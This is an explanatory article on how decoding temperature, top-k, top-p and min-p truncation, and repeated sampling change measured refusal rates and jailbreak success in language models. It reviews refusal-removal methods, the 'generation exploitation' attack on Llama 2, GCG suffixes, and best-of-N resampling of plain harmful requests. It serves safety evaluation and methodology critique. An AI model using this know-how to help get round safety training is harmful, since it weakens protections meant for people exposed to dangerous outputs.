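# How decoding temperature and sampling change the measured removal of refusal in language models

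## How decoding settings turn a model's probabilities into a refusal rate

A refusal is a reply in which a chat assistant built on a large language model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Researchers test this training by sending a model a fixed list of harmful requests and counting the refusals. People who try to remove refusal from a model, whether to study its mechanism or to publish a version without it, use the same count. When the count falls from nearly every request to nearly none, they report that refusal is gone.

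A measured refusal rate depends on the decoding settings as well as the model. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, and separate software, the decoder, picks one. One evaluator may set the decoder to always follow the most probable continuation, while another lets it pick at random in proportion to the probabilities. They can get different refusal rates from the same model and requests, and a model that never refuses under the first setting may sometimes refuse under the second.

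### From token scores to a reply

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the temperature, T, is a number that divides every score beforehand. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the rule in this form, where z_i is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary:

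p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The decoder picks one token, appends it to the text and passes the longer text back to the model, which computes new scores. This repeats until the model produces a stop token or the reply reaches a length limit. The probability of the reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

At T = 1, the decoder samples from the model's own distribution. Lower temperatures sharpen the distribution and higher ones flatten it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token as the temperature approaches zero, and every token becomes equally likely as the temperature grows very large. A temperature of exactly zero would require dividing by zero, so "temperature zero" in practice means greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each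 step. Greedy decoding doesn't look ahead, so the full reply it produces can be less probable than another that starts with a less probable token.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) shows the size of the effect by listing the probabilities for the next word in a sentence saying that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At T = 1, "light" had 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At T = 3, "light" had 34.4% and "sunlight" 8.1%, while the thousands of other tokens in the vocabulary, almost negligible before, shared more than half of the total.

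Few people run chat models at temperatures that high, but an evaluator who keeps the default is still choosing a temperature. La Rosa (2026) reports in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that typical defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0, with 0.6 in the configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in the inference program llama.cpp, and 1.0 in the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs. In its model cards, Mistral suggests 0.15, which is close to greedy decoding.

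### Barring improbable tokens

Most decoders also truncate, which means that they bar some tokens before drawing. Holtzman and colleagues traced incoherent output to what they named the unreliable tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. Three rules for cutting the tail are in wide use:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the probabilities it has collected add up to at least p.
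- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the leading token's. With the fraction at 10%, a leading token at 80% sets the bar at 8%, and a leading token at 5% sets it at half a percent.

The decoder then scales up the surviving probabilities so that they sum to one. Truncation therefore determines which tokens can appear, but it doesn't change the survivors' relative odds after temperature scaling. In the rainbow example at T = 3, top-p kept many tokens, including "light" at 38.2% and "sunlight" at 9.0%. Min-p kept only those two words, at 80.9% and 19.1%. The ratio between them was about 4.2 to 1 before truncation and after either method.

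For some truncation rules, it matters whether the decoder applies temperature before or after truncating. Temperature never changes the ranking of tokens, so top-k keeps the same set at every temperature. Top-p and min-p depend on the probabilities themselves, which flatten as temperature rises, so a decoder that applies temperature first keeps more tokens at higher temperatures. The set grows faster under top-p, as *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) explains, because min-p ties its threshold to the leading token's probability, which shrinks slowly. Some programs, including llama.cpp by default, truncate first and then apply temperature to the remaining tokens. La Rosa found that this order has little effect on accuracy at ordinary temperatures, but it can matter a good deal for refusal, as a worked case below shows.

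### What a refusal is, and where it starts

Models can refuse in several ways. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) labelled 11,000 replies from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using four types of refusal (direct, redirecting, selective and correction) and five of compliance, including answers with a disclaimer and incorrect answers. Most refusal counts reduce such distinctions to a yes or no from a judge, which may be a list of stock phrases, a trained classifier or another language model.

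Direct refusals tend to begin with the same few words, which makes decoding settings important. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, sent 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The more recent Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was even less varied. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that 87 of its 91 greedy refusals to one set of harmful prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I".

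These openings also make the rest of the reply more likely to be a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this by starting the replies of base models, which have had no safety training, with a refusal phrase. Without the phrase, a judge rated 68.6% of the Llama 2 base model's replies harmful. When the replies started with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that starts by declining usually goes on declining, and models learn that pattern from ordinary prose before any safety training. Qi and colleagues then compared the token probabilities of the base models and their safety-trained versions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than later on, which means safety training had mainly changed the opening.

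Whether a model refuses therefore depends largely on the first few tokens of its reply. If the decoder draws "I cannot", the rest of the refusal tends to follow, but if it draws something else, later tokens are much less likely to turn the reply back into a refusal. Qi and colleagues offer this as the reason why random sampling alone sometimes gets an answer out of a model that normally refuses. The model already leans toward refusing or answering before the reply begins. Howard and colleagues used its internal state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether greedy decoding would refuse, with an AUROC of at least 0.992 in all seven models they tested (1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance). The decoder's draw then either follows that leaning or departs from it.

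The opening words of a reply are still an imperfect sign of refusal. In the Llama-3.2 data, the phrase "I can't" accounted for about 88% of refusals, yet the probability of that phrase separated refused from answered prompts with an AUROC of only 0.764. The link is weaker still in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many replies to harmful requests from two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. The vast majority opened with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse, so a judge has to read these replies to the end. Even so, making the 8-billion-parameter model begin with a safety-related token such as "Safety" cut its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the judge counted as answered, from 37.4% to 4.5%.

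Removing refusal means changing the model so that it complies instead. One way is to edit the model's internal activity. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced refusal in 13 open chat models to a single internal direction, and erasing that direction stopped the models from refusing. Another way is fine-tuning, or further training, which according to Qi and colleagues also shifts the first few tokens most. Some refusal may survive either method. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different categories of refusal, and several components remained after one was removed.

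### Three rates from one probability

For a given prompt, model and full set of decoding settings, the per-prompt refusal probability, r, is the chance that one sampled reply is a refusal. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, estimated r directly by drawing 100 replies from Llama 2 for each of 200 prompts, half of them toxic, and taking the share that began with a refusal phrase. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) computes a version of r from the model's probabilities, without sampling. It sums the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal wordings, each one a product of token probabilities, so it misses any wording not on the list. Hu and colleagues also used a substitute that needs less computation than drawing 100 replies, the probability that the first token is a typical refusal opener such as "Sorry". Used as a detector of toxic prompts, this agreed well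 with the count from 100 replies, but the score for "Sorry" correlated only weakly with the refusal probability itself.

They observed that toxic prompts tended to have a raised refusal probability even where refusal remained less probable than an answer. Such a tendency can be measured, but a single greedy reply usually won't show it.

Benchmarks contain many prompts, so evaluators have to combine the separate values r_1, r_2 and so on into one figure. They do it in at least three ways.

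The greedy refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model refuses when each prompt gets one greedy reply. Greedy decoding uses no random draws, and each prompt counts as either refused or not refused.

The mean sampled refusal rate is the unweighted average, across the benchmark's prompts, of the probability that the model refuses each prompt. It measures how often a user who sends one of these prompts once would be refused. Evaluators estimate it by sampling several replies per prompt, and they need more replies to get smaller error bars.

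The at-least-one-of-K rate is the share of prompts for which some stated outcome occurs at least once in K replies. Suppose the outcome has probability p in a single draw. It fails to occur in one draw with probability 1 − p, and it fails in all K independent draws with probability (1 − p)^K, so it occurs at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model refuses with probability r on each reply, it complies with probability 1 − r, and the chance of at least one compliant reply in K draws is 1 − r^K. This formula assumes that the draws are independent under one fixed setting. Mathematics and coding benchmarks call the same expression pass@k. Many published success rates for attacks on safety training are also based on it, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn that such a rate cannot sensibly be compared with one based on a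 single reply.

The mean compliance rate doesn't determine the at-least-one-of-K rate. Suppose two models each comply with 20% of sampled requests on average. The first has a 20% chance of complying with any prompt, while the second always complies with a fifth of the prompts and never with the rest. With ten draws per prompt, the first model gives at least one compliant reply on 89% of the prompts (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.893). The second does so on 20%, however many draws the evaluator makes. Repeated sampling has no effect on prompts whose compliance probability is exactly zero or one, but it raises the rate a great deal on prompts where that probability is small but above zero, and temperature moves prompts into and out of that range.

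### A model with two outcomes

The effect of temperature on r is easiest to see in a stripped-down case. Suppose that one token settles everything and that only two tokens are possible, one leading to refusal with score a and one leading to compliance with score b. By the softmax formula, the odds of refusal (its probability divided by the probability of compliance) at temperature T are

exp(a / T) / exp(b / T) = exp((a − b) / T)

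At T = 1 the odds are exp(a − b). The odds at temperature T are therefore the odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. If r is the refusal probability at T = 1, the probability at temperature T is

r_T = r^(1/T) / ( r^(1/T) + (1 − r)^(1/T) )

The rainbow figures follow the same rule. At T = 1, the odds of "light" against "sunlight" were 98.3 to 1.3, or about 76 to 1. The cube root of 76 is about 4.2, and Nguyen and colleagues' table gives odds of 4.2 to 1 at T = 3.

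If an intact model refuses a prompt 90% of the time at T = 1, the odds of refusal are 9 to 1. At T = 2 the odds fall to the square root of that, 3 to 1, and the model refuses 75% of the time. If a model with refusal removed still refuses another prompt 5% of the time at T = 1, the odds are 1 to 19. At T = 0.5 the odds are squared to 1 to 361, and the model refuses about 0.3% of the time. At T = 2 they are roughly 1 to 4.4, and it refuses 19% of the time. The table also gives the chance of seeing the rarer outcome at least once in ten draws.

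| Setting | Intact model: refusal | Intact model: at least one compliance in 10 | Refusal-removed model: refusal | Refusal-removed model: at least one refusal in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 0.5 | 98.8% | 12% | 0.3% | 3% |
| T = 1 | 90% | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| T = 2 | 75% | 94% | 19% | 87% |

Raising the temperature moves the refusal rates for both prompts toward 50%, and lowering it moves them toward 0% or 100%. An evaluator who samples the intact model at T = 2 will see it comply with a quarter of the requests, and might conclude that its safety training is weak or that some intervention has damaged it. At the same temperature, the refusal-removed model starts refusing again, so the removal looks incomplete. Under greedy decoding, the intact model looks perfectly safe and the refusal-removed model looks perfectly free of refusal. These differences come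 only from the decoding settings, since both models are the same in every row.

Common default temperatures also differ enough to change the measured refusal rate. The prompt with a 5% refusal rate at T = 1 has a rate of 2.5% at T = 0.8 and 0.7% at T = 0.6. At T = 0.15, the model would refuse only a few times in a billion samples, a rate too low to distinguish from zero in any evaluation.

In this model, the greedy refusal rate is the share of prompts whose refusal probability exceeds one half, regardless of how far above or below one half each probability is. An intervention that lowered the refusal probability of every prompt from 51% to 49% would cut the greedy rate from 100% to zero while hardly changing what users see at T = 1. Lowering every probability from 99% to 51% would change far more of what they see but leave the greedy rate at 100%. Temperature cannot move a refusal probability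 across 50% here, because odds above one stay above one when raised to any positive power. A greedy rate of zero therefore shows that refusal is the less probable outcome on every prompt, but not whether its probability is 49% or one in a million.

### Where the two-outcome model fails

Real replies contain many tokens, and temperature affects the choice of each one. Suppose that the 90% probability of refusal depends on four tokens in a row, and that the model complies if any of them departs from the refusal. Each token then has a probability of about 97.4% of continuing the refusal at T = 1. At T = 2 that falls to 86%, and the probability that all four continue it is 55%, well below the 75% that the simple rule predicts. The real drop could be smaller, since a model that departs from one stock phrase can still refuse in other words.

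Temperature is applied to each token in turn, not to the whole reply. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that sampling token by token at low temperature differs from raising the probabilities of complete sequences to a power. In their example, one two-token sequence starts with a and has weight 0.40, while two others start with b and have weight 0.25 each. Sampling token by token at T = 0.5 squares the total weight for each first token, which gives 0.16 for a and 0.25 for b, so b is more likely. Squaring the weight of each complete sequence before adding gives 0.16 for a and 0.125 for b, so a is more likely. Greedy decoding also starts with b, and so ends on a sequence of weight 0.25 although one of weight 0.40 was available. The odds rule is therefore exact for two tokens at a single position, but an approximation when applied to the refusal probability of whole replies.

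Raising the temperature also shifts probability to other tokens in the vocabulary. "Light" and "sunlight" together held 99.6% of the probability at T = 1 and 42.5% at T = 3. The ratio between them still followed the rule, but most of the probability had moved to other tokens, which tends to make a long reply incoherent. Replies can degrade at lower temperatures too. La Rosa tested thirteen open models on a multiple-choice exam, and in six of them the share of replies that ran to the length limit or never stated a gradable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3. Such a reply to a harmful request is neither a refusal nor an answer, but a refusal rate with only two categories counts it as one or the other.

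Truncation can remove the rarer outcome entirely. The refusal-removed model from the earlier example refuses 5% of the time at T = 1. Adding top-p at 0.9 reduces that rate to zero, because the complying token's 95% probability already exceeds 0.9 and the decoder discards the refusing token. At T = 2, the rate depends on the order of operations. If the decoder applies temperature first, the complying token's probability falls to 81%, so top-p keeps the refusing token as well and the refusal rate is 19%. If the decoder truncates first, it has already discarded the refusing token, and the refusal rate is zero at any temperature. Two evaluators could therefore both report "T = 2, top-p 0.9" and measure 19% and 0% on the same model. Truncation can also hide compliance. A model that refuses a prompt 92% of the time would, under top-p at 0.9 with truncation first, refuse it every time at every temperature,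 and repeated sampling would never reveal the 8% chance of compliance.

Greedy decoding can also miss the more probable outcome. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the underlying problem in multiple-choice questions. Different wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", split its probability between them, so the most probable string may not express the most probable meaning. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) illustrates the same problem in reasoning tasks, with cases where several moderately probable paths to the correct answer are together more probable than the top single path, which leads to a wrong answer.

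Suppose a reply can open in four ways. "Sure" has a probability of 40% and leads to compliance, while "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" have 25%, 20% and 15% and all lead to refusal. The model refuses 60% of the time at T = 1, but greedy decoding always picks "Sure", so the measured refusal rate is 0%. Here the odds rule gets even the direction of change wrong. It predicts that refusal will rise from 60% to 69% at T = 0.5 and fall to 55% at T = 2. Calculating from the four token probabilities instead gives 44% and 68%, because cooling shifts probability toward the most likely opening, which is "Sure", and heating spreads it more evenly across the four openings, three of which lead to refusal.

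The example with refusal and compliance swapped may be closer to an intact chat model. If nearly all the model's refusals start with one stock phrase while its compliant replies start in many different ways, greedy decoding will favour refusal more than the probabilities warrant, and raising the temperature will lower the refusal rate faster than the two-outcome rule suggests. How far this holds for a given model depends on how it divides its probability among openings, which can't be measured from one greedy reply per prompt.

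## Llama 2: changed decoding settings compared with repeated sampling

In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed getting past the refusals of open chat models by changing only the decoding settings, without rewording the harmful request or retraining the model. They called the method generation exploitation and concluded that it beat a leading attack of the time, which appends a specially computed string to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues dispute that conclusion in a position paper for NeurIPS 2025, arguing that the two success rates measured different things. They also reran the experiment to see how much of the effect came from the settings and how much from asking many times.

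### The disputed comparison

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the rival attack, adds a string to each request and refines it over 500 rounds of optimisation. Huang and colleagues took the string from the last round, generated a single reply under one fixed setting, and judged that reply with a small classifier they had trained. GCG scored 0.31 on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

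For their own method, they drew eight replies to each request under each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 per request. A second classifier, trained like the judge but on different data, scored the replies and picked the one that looked most like a success, which the judge then labelled. The method scored 0.89 on the same model.

GCG therefore had one chance per request and generation exploitation had 392. Take a request that the model answers only 1% of the time. By the at-least-one-of-K formula, the chance of at least one answer in 392 independent replies is

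1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98

In fact, a rate of 0.89 needs even less. If every request had the same chance of success, about 0.56% per reply would be enough. (Both calculations assume that the second classifier always finds a successful reply if there is one. In the rerun, using it instead of the judge to pick the reply lowered the success rate only modestly.)

Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a medical study that measures two-year survival under one treatment and three-year survival under another. Both numbers may be accurate, but the difference between them doesn't show which treatment is better. For a closer match, they suggest taking 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces as it runs and counting a request as a success if any of the 392 works.

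A fair comparison can also account for the compute each attack uses. GCG runs 500 optimisation steps before producing its single reply, so counting replies understates its compute. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) recommends comparing attacks at the same budget or the same success rate, and keeping single-try results separate from many-try results. Generation exploitation might well do better at an equal budget, but the figures 0.89 and 0.31 don't show whether it does, because neither the budget nor the success rate was held fixed.

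### Forty-nine replies under every setting

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the test on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat models, using the same 100 harmful requests from the MaliciousInstruct set and the same 49 settings, which vary temperature, top-k and top-p. Their main change was to draw 49 replies instead of eight to each request under each setting, for a total of about 240,000 replies per model. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, above the original maximum of 1.0, to see whether the pattern continued.

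Sampling 49 replies per request gives two success rates for the same setting: the average over single replies (the one-answer rate) and the at-least-one-of-K rate with K = 49 (the best-of-49 rate). If a setting weakens refusal in the ordinary sense, the one-answer rate should rise. If the earlier result came from asking repeatedly, the one-answer rate could stay the same while the best-of-49 rate rose.

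On the 13B model, the one-answer rate stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting and rose only at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as temperature, k and p increased. Sampling noise is unlikely to have hidden a rise of several percentage points in the one-answer rate, because each one-answer rate is based on 4,900 replies to a fixed set of requests and has a standard error of at most 0.6 percentage points.

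This partly contradicts the 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, that paper presented some decoding strategies as making models more vulnerable even on a single reply. The 7B results support that claim more than the 13B results do, because the 7B model's single-reply rate rose more clearly with temperature.

The rerun closely followed the original, but the researchers changed the number format used in the computation because the original format was unstable on their hardware. Top-k sampling with k = 1 leaves the decoder only one token to choose from at each step, so all 49 replies to a request should be identical, but occasionally they differed. The researchers suspect that the new number format and the splitting of the model across several graphics processors caused the differences. Repeated sampling could therefore slightly increase the measured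 removal of refusal even under a setting equivalent to greedy decoding.

### Why the average can stay flat

Chouldechova and colleagues also estimated each request's chance of success under each setting and plotted the 100 estimates as a histogram. At low temperatures, many requests had effectively zero chance of success. At higher temperatures, more of these requests had a small chance, but the chance fell for many others, so the average stayed roughly the same.

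Temperature can change how likely a model is to answer each request without changing its average answer rate. Suppose that at a low temperature a model always answers 20 of 100 requests and never answers the other 80. At a higher temperature, it answers each of the 20 with 92% probability and each of the 80 with 2% probability. The average answer rate is 20% at both temperatures, since 20 × 0.92 + 80 × 0.02 = 20.

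| Replies per request | Requests answered at least once, low temperature | Requests answered at least once, higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 20% | 32% |
| 49 | 20% | 70% |
| 392 | 20% | nearly 100% |

An evaluator who samples one reply per request would find no difference between the two temperatures beyond chance, but an evaluator who samples 49 might report that raising the temperature had more than tripled the attack's success rate.

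The two models in the earlier example, which both complied 20% of the time on average, were an extreme case of this. The function 1 − (1 − p)^K is concave in p, so moving the individual chances closer together while keeping their average fixed never lowers the best-of-K rate and usually raises it.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe the change they saw as a rise in entropy, which here means that the requests are spread more evenly across the histogram's bars. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, can fall even as entropy rises, because chances that move away from zero or one often move closer to the mean. In the made-up case, the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.13.

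The two-outcome model of temperature predicts changes of this kind. Under its odds rule, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers a 90% chance of compliance to 75% and raises a 0.01% chance to 1%. The drop from 90% is much the larger change when each request is made only once. If each is made 49 times, the request that started at 90% is practically certain to succeed at least once at either temperature, while the other request's chance of at least one success rises from 0.5% to 39%.

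Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the same idea into a forecasting method. They assume that the success chances of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one with two shape parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries N, the share of requests with at least one success is then approximately

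1 − C · N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The parameter α describes how the chances behave near zero. When it is small, many requests have almost no chance of succeeding, and further tries gain little. Take two distributions that both average 20%, one with α = 0.1 and β = 0.4, the other with α = 1 and β = 4. After 49 tries, about 46% of requests have succeeded at least once in the first case and about 92% in the second. Doubling a large number of tries cuts the remaining failures by about 7% in the first and by half in the second.

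This form fits real attacks well enough to be useful. From 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates over 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. Success rates from a single try would have been a poor guide, because in their tests on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack succeeded less often than another on a single try but more often by 15 tries.

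### Plain requests asked fifty times

Many published attacks make several attempts per request, while the baseline, the unaltered request, gets only one. Chouldechova and colleagues found this imbalance in a comparison by Chu and colleagues, who tested 17 attack methods on eight models using 160 requests. Chu and colleagues scored each attack on the best of about 50 attempts but scored the baseline on a single reply. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline score was 0.31.

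Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each at T = 2.0, and the judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 0.88 on this model, with a margin of 0.04, and most of the others were below 0.6. The researchers conclude that a new attack scored on its best of several attempts should have to beat repeated sampling of the plain request.

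The 0.83 figure is less precise than it looks. Chu and colleagues used a different judge, so it can't be compared directly with 0.88. It is also unclear which model they used, because the main text gives the 7B chat model while the appendix describes running these requests on the 13B one. Many of the requests are also hardly harmful, so a safe model could reasonably answer some of them at any temperature. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy in one case, would be borderline in seven, and would be plainly allowed in two.

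The result still supports the argument that the attacks and the baseline were not compared on equal terms, however dangerous the requests are. The attacks and the plain resampling used the same 160 requests, and the rate measured from one answer per request again changed little between settings. The attacks had an advantage because they were given repeated tries that the baseline did not get.

### Flat averages in other models

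Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that decoding settings don't raise attack success by themselves, and that the gain comes from combining high-entropy settings with many replies. The evidence supports this well for Llama 2 13B Chat within the temperature range Huang and colleagues used, but it comes from one judge and 100 requests. The 7B model's results fit the conclusion less well.

Several later tests also found small effects on a single reply. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a refusal benchmark, first sampled six models at T = 0.7 and then retested them with greedy decoding, and the share of harmful requests they fulfilled hardly changed. Huang and two others co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 one. *Code Red!* (2025) used an optimiser to adjust temperature, top-p, top-k and a repetition penalty in ten models, aiming to make their answers to harmful programming requests as harmful as possible.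 After ten rounds per model, the settings had made little difference, although temperature mattered more than the others. Ten rounds is a short search, so it may have missed a more effective combination.

Other results suggest the opposite. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) measured an average failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature zero that rose steadily with temperature. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports a similar trend in two reasoning models with added safety training. On WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past refusals, the attack success rate against these models rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8. Raising top-p and top-k had milder effects.

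These findings don't necessarily conflict with a flat average in Llama 2. The average can stay level if some requests become less likely to succeed as others become more likely. Llama 2 13B averaged 20%, and some of its requests had high success rates that could fall. A model that refuses nearly everything has few such requests, so if raising the temperature changes its average, the average will tend to rise. The temperature at which the rise appears depends on how small each request's chance of success was to begin with.

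Part of the apparent disagreement comes from how evaluators choose requests or combine replies. *S-Eval* (2024) found that randomness made the Llama 2 and Qwen families less safe, with scores falling as temperature and top-p rose. But it tested each model only on requests that the model had answered safely under greedy decoding, so every score started at 100% and could not rise. In the made-up case above, the same selection would keep only the 80 requests that the model never answered at the low temperature. Their safety would fall from 100% to 98%, even though the average over all 100 requests didn't change, because the selection leaves out the requests that became safer.

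In *SafeChain* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 30% on a measure called Safe@K, but less than 20% once the temperature reached 1.2. Changing top-p and top-k had no significant effect. Safe@K is calculated from K replies to each request, so it can worsen without any change in the average reply.

### The rise at the highest temperatures

The 13B model's one-answer success rate, as scored by the judge, rose only at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, which are outside the range of the 2023 experiment. The rise therefore does little to support the original claim, but it limits how broadly the reply to that claim applies.

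One possible reason is that the model really did comply more often. Under the two-outcome rule, every individual chance approaches 50% as temperature rises, so an average that starts at 20% must eventually increase. The 13B model's line, which stays flat and then rises, is compatible with this.

The other possibility is that the replies became incoherent and the judge wrongly labeled them harmful. Huang and colleagues found that their judge labeled some replies containing only an end-of-text or unknown-token marker as harmful, and they filtered those out. Longer stretches of nonsense would pass such a filter.

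To decide between the two explanations for Llama 2, researchers would need to measure the judge's error rate at each temperature, ideally by having people read a sample of the replies. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge errors separately for each model and attack. It makes sense to report them separately for each temperature too, because a judge that works well on fluent text at T = 0.7 may not work at T = 2.0.

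### What a persistent user gets

Huang and colleagues' 0.89 is still meaningful as an estimate of how often someone would get at least one reply that the judge accepted if they sent each request to Llama 2 13B Chat 392 times under varied settings. They would not have to read all 392 replies, because the second classifier could pick out a promising one.

Such a user is realistic for an open model, because anyone who has downloaded Llama 2 can choose the decoding settings and make repeated attempts without being monitored. On a hosted service, the provider may be able to intervene. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* points out that a long run of near-identical requests looks suspicious and is easier to filter.

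The choice of setting matters a great deal to a user who repeats a request. Greedy decoding gives the same reply each time, apart from numerical glitches, so asking again gains almost nothing. At a higher temperature the replies vary, and 49 attempts can get answers to requests on which a single attempt would almost always fail. This effect depends on both the temperature and the repetition. A user who asks only once would have noticed little difference between most of the 49 settings on the 13B model.

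Repeated sampling doesn't require an unusual temperature to succeed either. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled 100 replies to each of 50 plain requests at temperature 0.8, a common default. A manual check found at least one success on about 42% of the requests, while three automatic judges gave figures from 50% to 100%.

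## Four models, twenty sampling settings, and the disagreement left at temperature zero

The Llama 2 experiments showed that an average success rate can stay level while the chances of success for individual requests rise or fall. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each request 20 times to four newer open models and checked whether the label changed. The label changed for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. For 5% to 12%, it changed even between runs at temperature zero, where the decoder makes no random draws.

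The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each answered 876 harmful requests at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), with five random seeds at each temperature, which gave 70,080 answers across the four models. A seed determines the decoder's random draws, so a new seed normally gives a new sample. Larsen did not truncate the token distribution, used no system prompt, and limited replies to 512 tokens.

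Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer (a hedged reply with warnings) or compliance. Llama 3.1 70B also labelled the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of these answers, but Claude labelled 8.3% of them as compliance and Llama 3.1 70B only 5.6%, so measured compliance was about 50% higher with Claude as the judge.

### The stability index

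Larsen scores each request with a Safety Stability Index (SSI), the share of its answers that have the most common label:

SSI = max(refusals, partial answers, compliant answers) / N

N is the number of answers, which is 20 for all settings together and 5 for a single temperature. The index is 1 when every answer has the same label and about one third when the labels split evenly. A request counts as unstable if its index over 20 answers is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 have the same label.

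One request for copyrighted content received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. The index depends heavily on how partial answers are counted. If they count as compliance, 18 of the 20 answers agree, the index rises to 0.90 and the request is classed as stable. If they count as refusals, 13 agree and the index is 0.65.

The index doesn't show which label is most common. A request scores 1.0 whether the model answers it all 20 times or refuses it all 20 times.

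The flip rate, the share of requests that receive at least two different labels, is a more sensitive measure because one differing answer is enough to count as a flip. Like the at-least-one-of-K rate, it grows with the number of answers per request. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, there is a 23% chance of seeing a flip in five answers and a 64% chance in twenty. Flip rates based on different numbers of answers are therefore not comparable, even for the same model at the same temperature.

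### Flip rates by model and temperature

The table gives the flip rates under the Claude judge. Each single-temperature rate is based on five answers per request, and the last column is based on all 20.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
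| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B changed most, with more than four times as many flips at T = 1.0 as at T = 0. Qwen 3 had the highest flip rate at T = 0 and hardly changed above 0.3. In all four models, the flip rate changed most between 0 and 0.3, when the decoder begins to sample at random. An evaluator who picks a low temperature to keep results steady therefore still gets much of the variation.

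Most of these flips are mild. Only 6.7% to 12.0% of requests were unstable by the 0.8 threshold. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate over all settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. So in more than half of the requests that flipped, the model only moved between refusing and giving a partial answer.

### Copyright requests

Instability varied by subject. Larsen sorted the requests into 12 categories by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, with a mean index of 0.568. The models complied with copyright requests 45.9% of the time. The unstable share was 22% for hacking and 20% for misinformation, and none of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable. Larsen attributes the difference to safety training that gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful.

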